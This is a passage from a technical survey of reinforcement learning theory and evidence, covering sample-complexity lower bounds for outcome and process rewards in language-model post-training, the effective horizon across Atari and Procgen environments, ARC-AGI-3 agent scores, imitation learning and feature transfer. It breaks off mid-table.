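up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that is 12,000 queries, ignoring constants. Failed attempts leave the model unchanged, so each useful success costs about 1/α attempts. If the likelihood is one in a million, the number rises to about 100 million. If the base model does no better than random guessing, 1/α is *k*^N, which is about 10³⁰ even for two tokens and a length of 100.

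Most sets of prompts include both easy and hard ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the likelihood quantile at level ε as, roughly, the value that the base model's likelihood exceeds on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. Suppose the likelihood is at least 0.01 on 90% of prompts and practically zero on the rest. The quantile at the 15% level is then at least 0.01, so the learner can reduce its error to 15% with relatively few queries. The quantile at the 5% level is practically zero, so reducing the error to 5% may take exponentially many queries.

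No algorithm that relies on outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better pre-training does not remove the problem either, because every pre-training method can leave the quantile at level ε as low as *k*^(−N) when it has fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples. With many more examples, pre-training already reduces the error to about ε, so outcome rewards can add little.

With a process reward, the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. The learner finds out after each token whether the response so far is correct, so it can try different tokens at one position until it finds the right one, keep it and move on. This takes about *k* tries per position, and the total number of queries is at most of order (N*k* + 1/ε)/γ². For a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a response length of 128, the factor of 5 × 10¹⁹² falls to 4,096.

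Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tried both rewards on an artificial task of this size, with 32 groups of similar prompts. After pre-training, the likelihood of a correct response was below 10⁻¹² for four of the groups. They then trained for 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each. With outcome rewards, the likelihood for those four groups stayed at zero and the overall error levelled off. With process rewards, their average likelihood rose and the error kept falling. The failure with outcome rewards was predictable, because four million attempts at a likelihood below 10⁻¹² will almost certainly produce no success. The experiment does not show how often real models face such prompts.

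They also tested Qwen3-8B before and after post-training on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile at the higher levels, but both versions scored zero on the hardest problems. This is weak evidence of a barrier, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

### Resuming from a partial response

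A learner can also avoid the exponential lower bound if it can choose where each attempt begins. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) compares learners that must start every response from the beginning with learners that can return to a partial response, or prefix. Being able to return to a prefix is the language-model version of having a local simulator.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and favours one hidden sequence of 100 tokens. As long as its text follows the sequence, it picks the sequence's next token with probability 75%. After one wrong token, it picks the rest of the response at random. The learner's task is to find the sequence.

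If every attempt starts from the beginning, the learner gets information about the last token only when the first 99 are right, which happens with probability 0.75⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³. To identify the last token with probability two thirds, it needs at least

$$\frac{1}{3\times 0.75^{99}}\approx 7.8\times 10^{11}$$

queries. Seeing the model's full probabilities for every token along the way would not help, because the attempts that leave the sequence contain no information about its last token.

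A learner that can return to prefixes samples the first token repeatedly and keeps the more frequent one. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. For a sequence of H tokens from a vocabulary of K and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples per position is

$$m=\left\lceil \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{H(K-1)}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

where Δ is the difference in probability between the right token and a wrong one. Here Δ is 0.5, so a failure probability of 5% requires 61 samples per position, or 6,100 in total.

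Rege proves that the same gap can appear in post-training with an outcome reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model. A learner that can start the model from any prefix needs one reward query and a number of model queries that grows like H log H. Without that ability, a learner with any fixed number of reward queries needs exponentially many model queries in the worst case. Anyone who has a model's weights can start it from any prefix, so for them the obstacle is an avoidable result of the usual training procedure. It is harder to avoid for someone whose interface returns only complete responses and their token probabilities.

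In a related result, Foster and colleagues show that if π★ can also be written as a token-by-token model with the available features, a learner that explores one token at a time can replace C with its counterpart for a single token. If a base model gives each of 100 correct tokens a probability of 75%, the coefficient can be about 3 × 10¹² for the whole response but is at most 4/3 for a single token.

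### New abilities or sharper old ones?

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities. Training may instead "sharpen" the base model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that training raises pass@1 but that the base model overtakes the trained one when *k* is in the hundreds.

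Much of the newest evidence fits this pattern. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Some of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit, and some from more often correctly answering problems that the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. When Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% of these successes held up. However, the starting models had already learned to reason at length from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

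*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop would be a single problem on a test of 30, so I would not make much of it.

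Other experiments also found gains at larger *k*. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-training checkpoint raises both pass@1 and pass@32, while applying it after supervised fine-tuning only sharpens the model. *KARL* (2026) trains a model to search for information. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two attempts is better than the base model's best in 16. Sharpening could also explain this result. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%, the trained model has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, while the base model has only a 28% chance in 16.

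Clay and colleagues tested process rewards on one competition problem, which their model initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training with an outcome reward raised this only to 10.2%, but rewarding each of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that the limits of reinforcement learning come from sparse rewards. However, the initial success rate was not close to zero, and writing the process reward required knowing the solution. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer, so that its success rate was close to zero, the same process reward helped it reach more of the intermediate results, but it never reached the answer.

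Better exploration may also help. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave the model a bonus for responses whose internal representations differed from those of its other attempts. This removed the usual loss at large *k*. On a competition test, their model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model with standard training did in 256.

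Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. It will probably fail 256 times in a row, so a trained model that solves the problem appears to have a new ability. But a training run with a million attempts at the problem would include about a hundred successes to learn from. This is sharpening by the standard of the theorems, although a user who asks once gets an answer the base model would almost never have given. A test with a few hundred attempts can't distinguish a likelihood of 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻³⁰, even though the theorems have very different implications for the two. Most of the evidence also comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to the largest training runs.

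### Training with partial solutions

A model trained with GRPO, a common training method, learns nothing from a problem it never solves. GRPO compares the reward of each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so if they all fail, there is no difference to learn from. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that a 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in a popular training set when given 32 attempts at each.

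POPE lets the model start some attempts from part of a human solution. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues look for the shortest opening section of the solution that lets the model succeed at least once. Half of the hard training prompts include this section. The model trains only on the text it writes, not on the human text.

The table shows success rates in per cent for one attempt and for 16. The hard problems are the ones used in training, and HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

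| Training | Hard problems | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 7.4 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Standard, hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 / 42.5 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Standard, with 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 / 25.1 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 / 36.4 | 40.5 / 70.4 |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 24.5 / 48.1 |

Adding easy problems to standard training makes the model much worse at the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model where it already earns rewards, while progress elsewhere stalls. POPE largely avoids this effect.

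The model also improves on hard problems when it gets no help. Qu and colleagues suggest that it often restates or revises the human-written opening, and so learns to continue from points it could reach by itself. When they told it not to repeat any of the opening, it solved more problems with help but did worse without help.

These results fit the theory of prefix access, but they don't show a model overcoming the barrier on its own, because a person supplied the prefixes. The model also had some chance of solving the hard problems. Qu and colleagues chose problems that it had failed 128 times in a row, but it solved them in 0.6% of later attempts and improved on them considerably with standard training. They expect that a partial solution may not be enough for problems that require knowledge the model lacks.

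*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used full solutions from a teacher, but only for 20 problems in each of three rounds. The model imitated these solutions before reinforcement learning continued on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. Here too, some of the new ability probably came from the teacher.

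### What the theorems leave out

The theorems about coverage and likelihood assume fixed features and a linear final layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the post-training of real models roughly fits these assumptions. But real training can change every layer, so practice on one problem may make the model more likely to solve another. The lower bounds apply to the worst set of prompts, so they don't rule this out.

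The assumption of a single correct response is probably the least realistic. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, each of which can be worded in many ways. With 32 possible tokens and a response length of 128, random guessing finds a unique correct response with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁹³. If 31 of the 32 tokens were acceptable at every step, it would succeed 1.7% of the time. A real model's chance of earning the reward is the total probability of all the responses that would earn it, which can be far higher than the probability of any one of them.

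The argument that process rewards avoid the lower bounds assumes an idealised judge that is right about every step. A judge with a 99% chance of being right at each step, independently of the others, would have only a 28% chance of assessing all 128 steps of a response correctly. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently.

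## Do worst-case bounds predict where agents fail?

A lower bound concerns the hardest tasks in a class, which engineers may rarely meet. The hard tasks in the proofs usually give the agent no sign of progress until it has done everything right, while most games and robotic tasks have more structure. But Du and colleagues found that hard tasks exist for almost any random choice of features, and real agents can fail after slight changes to their environment. Researchers can settle part of this question by measurement.

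### Theory and practice in 155 environments

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) collected 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 small grid puzzles. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps. They enumerated every state, often millions per environment, to calculate each theoretical bound. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

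The table shows how well five bounds matched PPO's results. The correlation measures how closely each bound's ranking of the environments PPO solved matches their ranking by the number of steps PPO needed. The next column gives the factor by which the bound was typically wrong. The last gives the share of environments where the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed, using the best possible cut-off.

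| Basis of the bound | Correlation | Typical error | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of action sequences (worst case) | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 10⁵ | 75% |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Someone who always predicted success would be right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound is almost useless as a forecast.

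A surprising pattern motivated the effective horizon. In 104 of the environments, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would earn the most reward if it acted randomly afterwards. PPO solved 77% of these environments, but only 29% of the others.

### Calculating the effective horizon

The definition uses a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step, GORP tries every sequence of *k* actions and follows each with *m* episodes' worth of random play. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and moves on to the next step. With A actions and H steps per episode, this takes H²A^*k* *m* steps in total. Let *m_k* be the smallest *m* that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

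$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\left(k+\log_A m_k\right),$$

so GORP needs H² A^(H_eff) steps. The effective horizon takes the place of H in the exponent of the worst-case bound.

Consider three tasks with four actions and 20 steps:

- **Frequent rewards.** Each correct action earns 1, until the first mistake ends all further rewards. A correct action is always followed by a total of at least 1 and a wrong one by 0, so *k* = 1 and *m* = 1 are enough. The effective horizon is 1, and GORP needs 1,600 steps.
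- **A tempting alternative.** At the start, three actions earn 0.6 and end the episode. The fourth opens a room where one action earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Random play in the room averages 0.25, so with *k* = 1 GORP usually takes the 0.6, and more random play only makes this likelier. With *k* = 2 it finds the better reward at once. The effective horizon is 2, and GORP needs at most 6,400 steps.
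- **One rewarded leaf.** Random play almost never reaches the reward. The effective horizon is about 19.5, and GORP needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps.

Delaying the rewards in the first task until the end of the episode would not change the task's effective horizon, because random play after a correct action would still earn more than random play after a mistake. A late reward is therefore not enough to make a task hard for GORP.

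Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road. With three actions, that gives a bound of about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound is above 10²⁵ steps, while PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Most of these environments are therefore far easier than the worst case, as critics of lower bounds would expect. But PPO and DQN both failed in 36 of the 155, and none of those environments was designed to prove a theorem. Deep reinforcement learning rarely worked where the effective horizon was long. In such environments, an agent that explores at random has much the same problem as in the tree, because its rewards barely distinguish good actions from bad ones.

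An agent that explores systematically, or starts from a good policy, may succeed where random play fails, so the effective horizon is not a lower bound for every algorithm. To account for a good starting policy, Laidlaw and colleagues replace GORP's random play with a pre-trained policy, which has the same role as the base model in language-model training. Their measure predicted the effect of such policies on PPO well. It was less reliable for reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards. There, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

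Calculating the effective horizon also requires a full table of the environment. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) had to estimate it by simulation even for random trees with at most 122 states. For now, the effective horizon is more useful for explaining a result than for deciding whether to train an agent.

### What the agent sees

In a deterministic environment, an agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, prevented this by adding a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeats the agent's previous action. Their algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but trains a neural network to predict the results of random play in states it has not visited. It then improves the predictions by looking a few steps ahead.

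SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 modified environments, compared with 76 for DQN, 96 for PPO and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none where both failed. So in many benchmarks, ordinary regression on randomly collected data is enough to find good actions, unlike in the tree with one rewarded leaf. The comparison somewhat favours SQIRL, because Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment.

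Measures based on a table of states can still miss much of the difficulty. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) presented experiments with neural networks as evidence that such measures apply widely. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a new set of environments called Pharos. Its experiments trained DQN on small grids and on versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. In each environment, the agent received either images or a list of numbers describing the state.

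A linear model was used to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon, the gaps between good and bad actions, and the time needed to travel between distant states. A single model for all the environments explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate models explained 60% for agents that received numbers and 30% for agents that received images. Receiving images instead of numbers made the grids harder but made Freeway and Breakout easier, although the underlying task was the same.

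These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.81, because Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan did not vary the agent's input within an environment. They also measured the time needed to find an optimal policy, not the reward lost while learning. Pharos has only four kinds of environment, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a task's states, actions and rewards are not enough to predict how a neural network will perform.

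Measures that don't need a table have problems too. One method runs thousands of untrained networks and calculates how strongly their weights affect the reward. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two such measures on simulated robot arms. One rated a two-joint arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm, and the other rated rare rewards as easier to learn from than frequent ones. Both ratings contradict ordinary experience in robotics and reinforcement learning.

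### New levels and new rooms

All these experiments test agents in the environment where they trained, so they don't measure how well agents handle new tasks. Cobbe and colleagues introduced an early large test of this, Procgen, in 2019. They found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The guarantee of Ye and colleagues requires millions of training tasks even for a small network, so it looks very pessimistic for such games, although the two figures measure different things.

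Even so, 10,000 levels is a lot for one simple game. Agents trained on only 200 levels failed partly because of the training method, since LEEP and ExpGen did better than PPO in several games with the same levels. These failures therefore do not show that the games are hard in the theorems' sense.

Agents can also fail when the rules stay the same and only the place changes. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two kinds of agent to predict the effects of their actions in one room of a four-room grid, then tested the predictions in the other three rooms without further training. When the agents received their position and direction, the prediction error rose in the new rooms. When they received their distances from nearby obstacles instead, the error stayed much more stable. When they received both, the results were intermediate.

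A room further along the grid has coordinates that the agent has never seen, even if a step forward works the same way there. Using distances to obstacles instead of coordinates removes this difference, but a designer has to know that position is irrelevant. One of the agents also learned its own internal representation, but this did not reliably remove the difference. The experiment is small and measures prediction errors, not rewards, so it can't show how much worse the agents would act. But agents that plan with learned models depend on such predictions, and Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that learned simulators can be badly wrong outside their training data.

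This result suggests a compromise between the two views of the lower bounds. Real tasks may have plenty of shared structure, as the optimists believe, but an agent can still fail because its representation hides that structure. The hard features of Du and colleagues are an extreme case because they contain no information about the reward.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests agents on unfamiliar games. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, checked that people can solve every game.

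AI agents now do very well on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with another harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The table adds newer scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

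| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

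The choice of harness matters a great deal when comparing models. In the theory of generalisation, memory is part of the agent, and given the results of Yamin and colleagues, it is unsurprising that better memory raises the scores so much.

Smaller systems can also learn these games without retraining. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that runs offline on a single graphics card. The agent tests hypotheses about a game by taking short series of actions, and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard in December, with no weights trained on the test games.

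These scores are strong evidence against the idea that AI agents can only repeat what they practised in training. They are still consistent with the lower bounds, for two reasons. First, the agents are allowed to experiment in each new game, so their task is fast learning rather than following a fixed policy without memory. Second, people can solve every game, so the test contains nothing like a combination lock with a trillion settings, which people would also fail to open.

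Games that humans can solve are a reasonable sample for judging whether AI can take over tasks that people already do, but they poorly represent tasks that nobody can do yet, where rewards may be rarer and human intuitions less useful. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key open question is how robustly Astra can model new environments, and expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

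The scores also don't measure how much training this ability required. Malik and colleagues' theorem is consistent with an agent handling new tasks easily after an enormous amount of training on related ones. Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works. Without knowing how many tasks it trained on and how varied they were, outsiders can't tell whether it needed few or very many to learn to generalise.

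## Which assumptions make generalisation tractable, and what do they cost the designer?

In the tree with one rewarded leaf, the agent lacks only the path to the reward, which someone who knows it can demonstrate once. With 30 steps and two actions at each step, that demonstration replaces hundreds of millions of episodes of search. Many of the other lower bounds also depend on the agent lacking something that a designer might be able to provide. Providing it usually means assuming something about the tasks, and some of these assumptions are hard to test.

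### Learning from an expert

The exponential lower bound that Du and colleagues proved for linear policies applies only to agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that watches an expert needs only polynomially many demonstrations.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning. Suppose there are *N* candidate policies, one of them is the expert's, and none of them acts at random. The learner keeps a candidate that agrees with every action in *n* demonstrations. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in more than a share ε of episodes passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which is below e^(−*n*ε). With probability 1 − δ, no such candidate survives if

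$$n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The surviving policy then behaves exactly like the expert in at least a fraction 1 − ε of its episodes, so its average return is at most ε below the expert's if the total reward in an episode is at most 1. For about a trillion candidate policies (4²⁰), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 307 demonstrations. In the chain of good and bad states, an agent that had to search among the same number of policies needed at least 1.5 trillion episodes.

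This bound does not depend on the horizon, even though cloning has a reputation for getting worse in long tasks. The usual argument for this counts mistakes per step. After one mistake, the agent may reach a state that no demonstration covers and lose all reward from then on. If it errs on 0.1% of steps in a 100-step task with a reward of 1 per step, it can lose about 5 on average. If it could recover and lose only 1 per mistake, it would lose 0.1 on average. In tasks where the agent can recover, the DAgger algorithm exploits this by letting the agent act while the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action.

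Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller than this suggests. If cloning uses the logarithmic loss (a standard training objective) and one deterministic policy for all steps, it loses at most on the order of H log *N*/*n* when each step is worth up to 1. Querying the expert during training cannot improve on this bound without further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had proved that a factor of H² is unavoidable even with such queries. The two results are compatible because the earlier one allows a separate policy for each step, which makes log *N* grow in proportion to H. In experiments with the walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's relative loss did not grow with the horizon.

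The expert may not have to demonstrate whole episodes. According to *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022), a few queries are enough if the agent can also reset the environment and the value function is linear.

### Off the demonstrated path

A clone can exactly copy an expert's choice between "left" and "right", but it can only approximate a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps disturbances by itself. At 10% growth per step, an error of 0.1 millimetres becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

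The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. The learner can't identify its system from the demonstrations. Applying no control would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore lets errors grow in one of the systems. In a simulation built on this idea, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

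Cloning did better in the simulation when the policy chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without new observations in between. Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, which a designer might arrange by starting the expert from slightly wrong positions. Without such spread, every method that learns only from demonstrations has exponentially growing error in at least one unstable system.

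New tasks are a further problem, because an expert who knows the task may demonstrate a solution that works nowhere else. The theorem in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* contains an error term that grows with √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is how much information about the particular task the expert uses and *m* is the number of demonstrated tasks. Cutting *I* to a quarter therefore reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. When the researchers hid the hole's shape from people controlling a real peg-insertion robot, policies trained to imitate them coped better with new shapes. Hiding information only helps if the expert can still do the task without it.

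### Features learned on other tasks

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns features from several source tasks and then trains on a target task. All the tasks are low-rank MDPs with transition probabilities φ(*s*,*a*)·μ(*s′*). They share the unknown features φ and differ only in μ. For every state *s′*, the target's μ(*s′*) must be a weighted sum of the source tasks' μ(*s′*), so any transition that is possible in the target must also be possible in at least one source task.

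Over *T* episodes in the target, the agent's regret is at most of order

$$\bar\alpha\,H^2 d^{1.5}\sqrt{T},$$

where ᾱ measures the size of the weights and is 1 if the target is a mixture of the source tasks. Apart from ᾱ, this matches a standard bound for an agent that knows the true features from the start. The source tasks bear the cost. With ten features, 20 steps, four actions, five source tasks and a million target episodes, the bound comes to about 8 × 10²⁵ simulator queries per source task, even if those tasks are as easy to explore as possible.

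The agent also needs a generative model of each source task. Suppose it learns features in two buildings whose camera images have nothing in common. It might label the kitchen 1 and the hall 2 in one building, and do the reverse in the other. Each labelling is perfect in its own building, but in a target that mixes images from both, label 1 covers both kitchens and halls. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any policy built on such features can lose at least half the reward. Their algorithm avoids this by taking a state from one task and simulating the next step in another, which makes the labels consistent across tasks.

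The algorithm was tested on combination locks with 25 steps and rich observations. When all tasks shared observations, an agent with transferred features solved the target task after about 7,800 episodes, compared with 181,000 for an agent that learned from scratch and 7,000 for one with the true features. When each source task had its own observations, the agent with transferred features still needed about 7,800 episodes if it had simulators of the source tasks, but it never solved the target task if it had only online access to them.

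Training on many tasks at once can also save samples within those tasks. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proves this for non-linear features. For *M* lever problems that share *k* features, the regret bound grows with the square root of *Mk* + log 𝒩, where log 𝒩 is the complexity of the feature class. Learning each problem separately replaces this sum with about *M*(*k* + log 𝒩). With 100 tasks, five features and log 𝒩 = 10,000, learning the tasks together makes the bound almost ten times smaller.

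To transfer the learned features to a new task, Lu and colleagues assume that the new task's weights are a combination of the training tasks' weights. If no training task ever rewarded the robot for saving battery, the learned features may leave out the battery level. *Beyond Task Diversity* needs no diversity condition on the tasks, but it covers only linear bandits. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relaxes the low-rank condition instead, allowing the transitions to depart from that structure in a few places.

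### The same task through different sensors

Stronger assumptions allow the agent to reuse a whole policy. In *Learning to Undo*, Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026) consider a target task that is the same as the source task but observed through different sensors, such as a camera instead of a position reading. They assume that some unknown "undo" map turns the target's features back into the source's.

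LUMOS plays the same fixed sequence of actions in the source and target tasks. Since the underlying states follow the same distribution, target features correctly mapped back to source features should have the same averages as the source features at every step. LUMOS searches for a map that makes these averages match, then applies the source policy. It needs no rewards from the target task.

The number of target episodes needed is of order *d*²H/ε² if the map is linear, Q★ is linear in the source features, and the action sequence explores all *d* directions of the target's features about equally well. For 30 features, 30 steps and a loss of 1, that is 27,000 episodes. Learning from scratch with linear Q★ can take exponentially many episodes, but the two bounds are not quite comparable because the exponential one also covers tasks where no such action sequence exists.

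Mahajan and colleagues tested LUMOS by rotating the coordinates of simulated robots, giving them ten times as many sensor readings, and replacing symbolic maps of an Atari-style game with pixels. LUMOS often came close to the best performance with a tenth of the samples that learning from scratch required, but it needed practically unlimited access to a source task that the agent had already solved.

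### Extending one context to its neighbours

Sometimes the designer knows how the tasks vary. For example, they may know a robot's equations of motion except for the friction. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses such knowledge to train for a range of tasks with data from only one.

Suppose a cart's next speed is *v* + *a* − *cv*, where *v* is its current speed, *a* its acceleration and *c* the friction. With *v* = 2, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the next speed is 2.3. Its derivative with respect to friction is −*v*, or −2, so at a friction of 0.15 the next speed should be 2.3 − 2 × 0.05 = 2.2. The learner can add this invented sample to its training data without running the cart at the higher friction. The result is exact here because the next speed is linear in friction, but in general it is a first-order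 approximation.

The context-enhanced Bellman equation is the ordinary recursion for Q, applied to these approximate transitions and rewards. For a fixed policy, the resulting error in Q is at most

$$\frac{\|c-c_0\|^2}{1-\gamma}\,B,$$

where *c*₀ is the training context, *c* the new one, and *B* depends mainly on how sharply the rewards and transitions curve. With γ = 0.95 and *B* = 1, a change of 0.1 in the context gives an error of at most 0.2, and a change of 0.3 gives 1.8. Under the Simulation Lemma, by contrast, the bound grows in proportion to the change itself, so the new method has its advantage close to the training context.

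The theorem's other conditions are restrictive. If each action is added to the state and γ is 0.95, the theorem allows the policy's action to change by only about 0.05 when the state changes by 1. Few useful controllers react that weakly, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Chapman and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training in a single context and with domain randomisation, which used real data from nearby contexts. The invented samples mostly worked about as well as the real ones on a pendulum with varying gravity and goals, and on simulated robots that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. Both methods usually beat ordinary training, though not at the highest running speeds. The sampling method requires deterministic transitions and a context that the agent can observe, so it would not help an agent find a dock hidden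 at one end of a corridor.

### Choosing the training tasks

A designer with thousands of possible training tasks may not need them all. If 700 corridors have the dock on the right and 300 have it on the left, the designer might train on just one corridor of each kind, with weights of 700 and 300. Zhan, Toso and Anderson (2025) automate this choice in *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the direction in which each task would change the initial policy, then pick a small set of tasks that includes a close match for every other task. They weight each chosen task by the number of tasks it represents.

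The aim is a starting policy that adapts to a new task in a few training steps. If the pool is large and its tasks are similar enough, selecting among them reduces the number of samples by a factor of order 1/ε, or about a hundred for ε = 0.01. The guarantee is only that training reaches a point where it stops making progress, and the policy there may not be good. The method also compares the tasks only at the initial policy. In a collection of trees with different rewarded leaves, that policy would almost never earn a reward, so all the tasks would look identical.

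No selection can help if the pool is unlike the tasks in deployment. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the difference between training and test performance by a sum that includes

$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{1-\gamma},$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the training distribution is from the test distribution. Other terms can shrink as the number of training tasks grows, but this one stays the same. With γ = 0.95, *D* = 0.01 already contributes 2.8 out of a maximum total reward of 20.

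Designers often train broadly on purpose, but *D* becomes infinite if training includes tasks that never occur in deployment. Liu therefore analyses this case separately. In that analysis, extra tasks help only if enough of them are relevant. Suppose a designer goes from 100 training tasks to 1,000, but still only ten are relevant. The bound improves only if the average information term falls more than tenfold. A worse bound is a reason to doubt that variety alone will help, though it does not prove that performance will be worse.

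### What the designer has to provide

Before deployment, a designer can check whether a simulator allows resets, but not whether a condition holds in unseen tasks. The last column of the table is a judgement based on each method's assumptions.

| Obstacle | What removes it | What the designer must provide | Can this be checked before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must search for a rewarded path | Demonstrations | An expert who can do the task, with data from around the usual path | Partly, by running the clone in tests |
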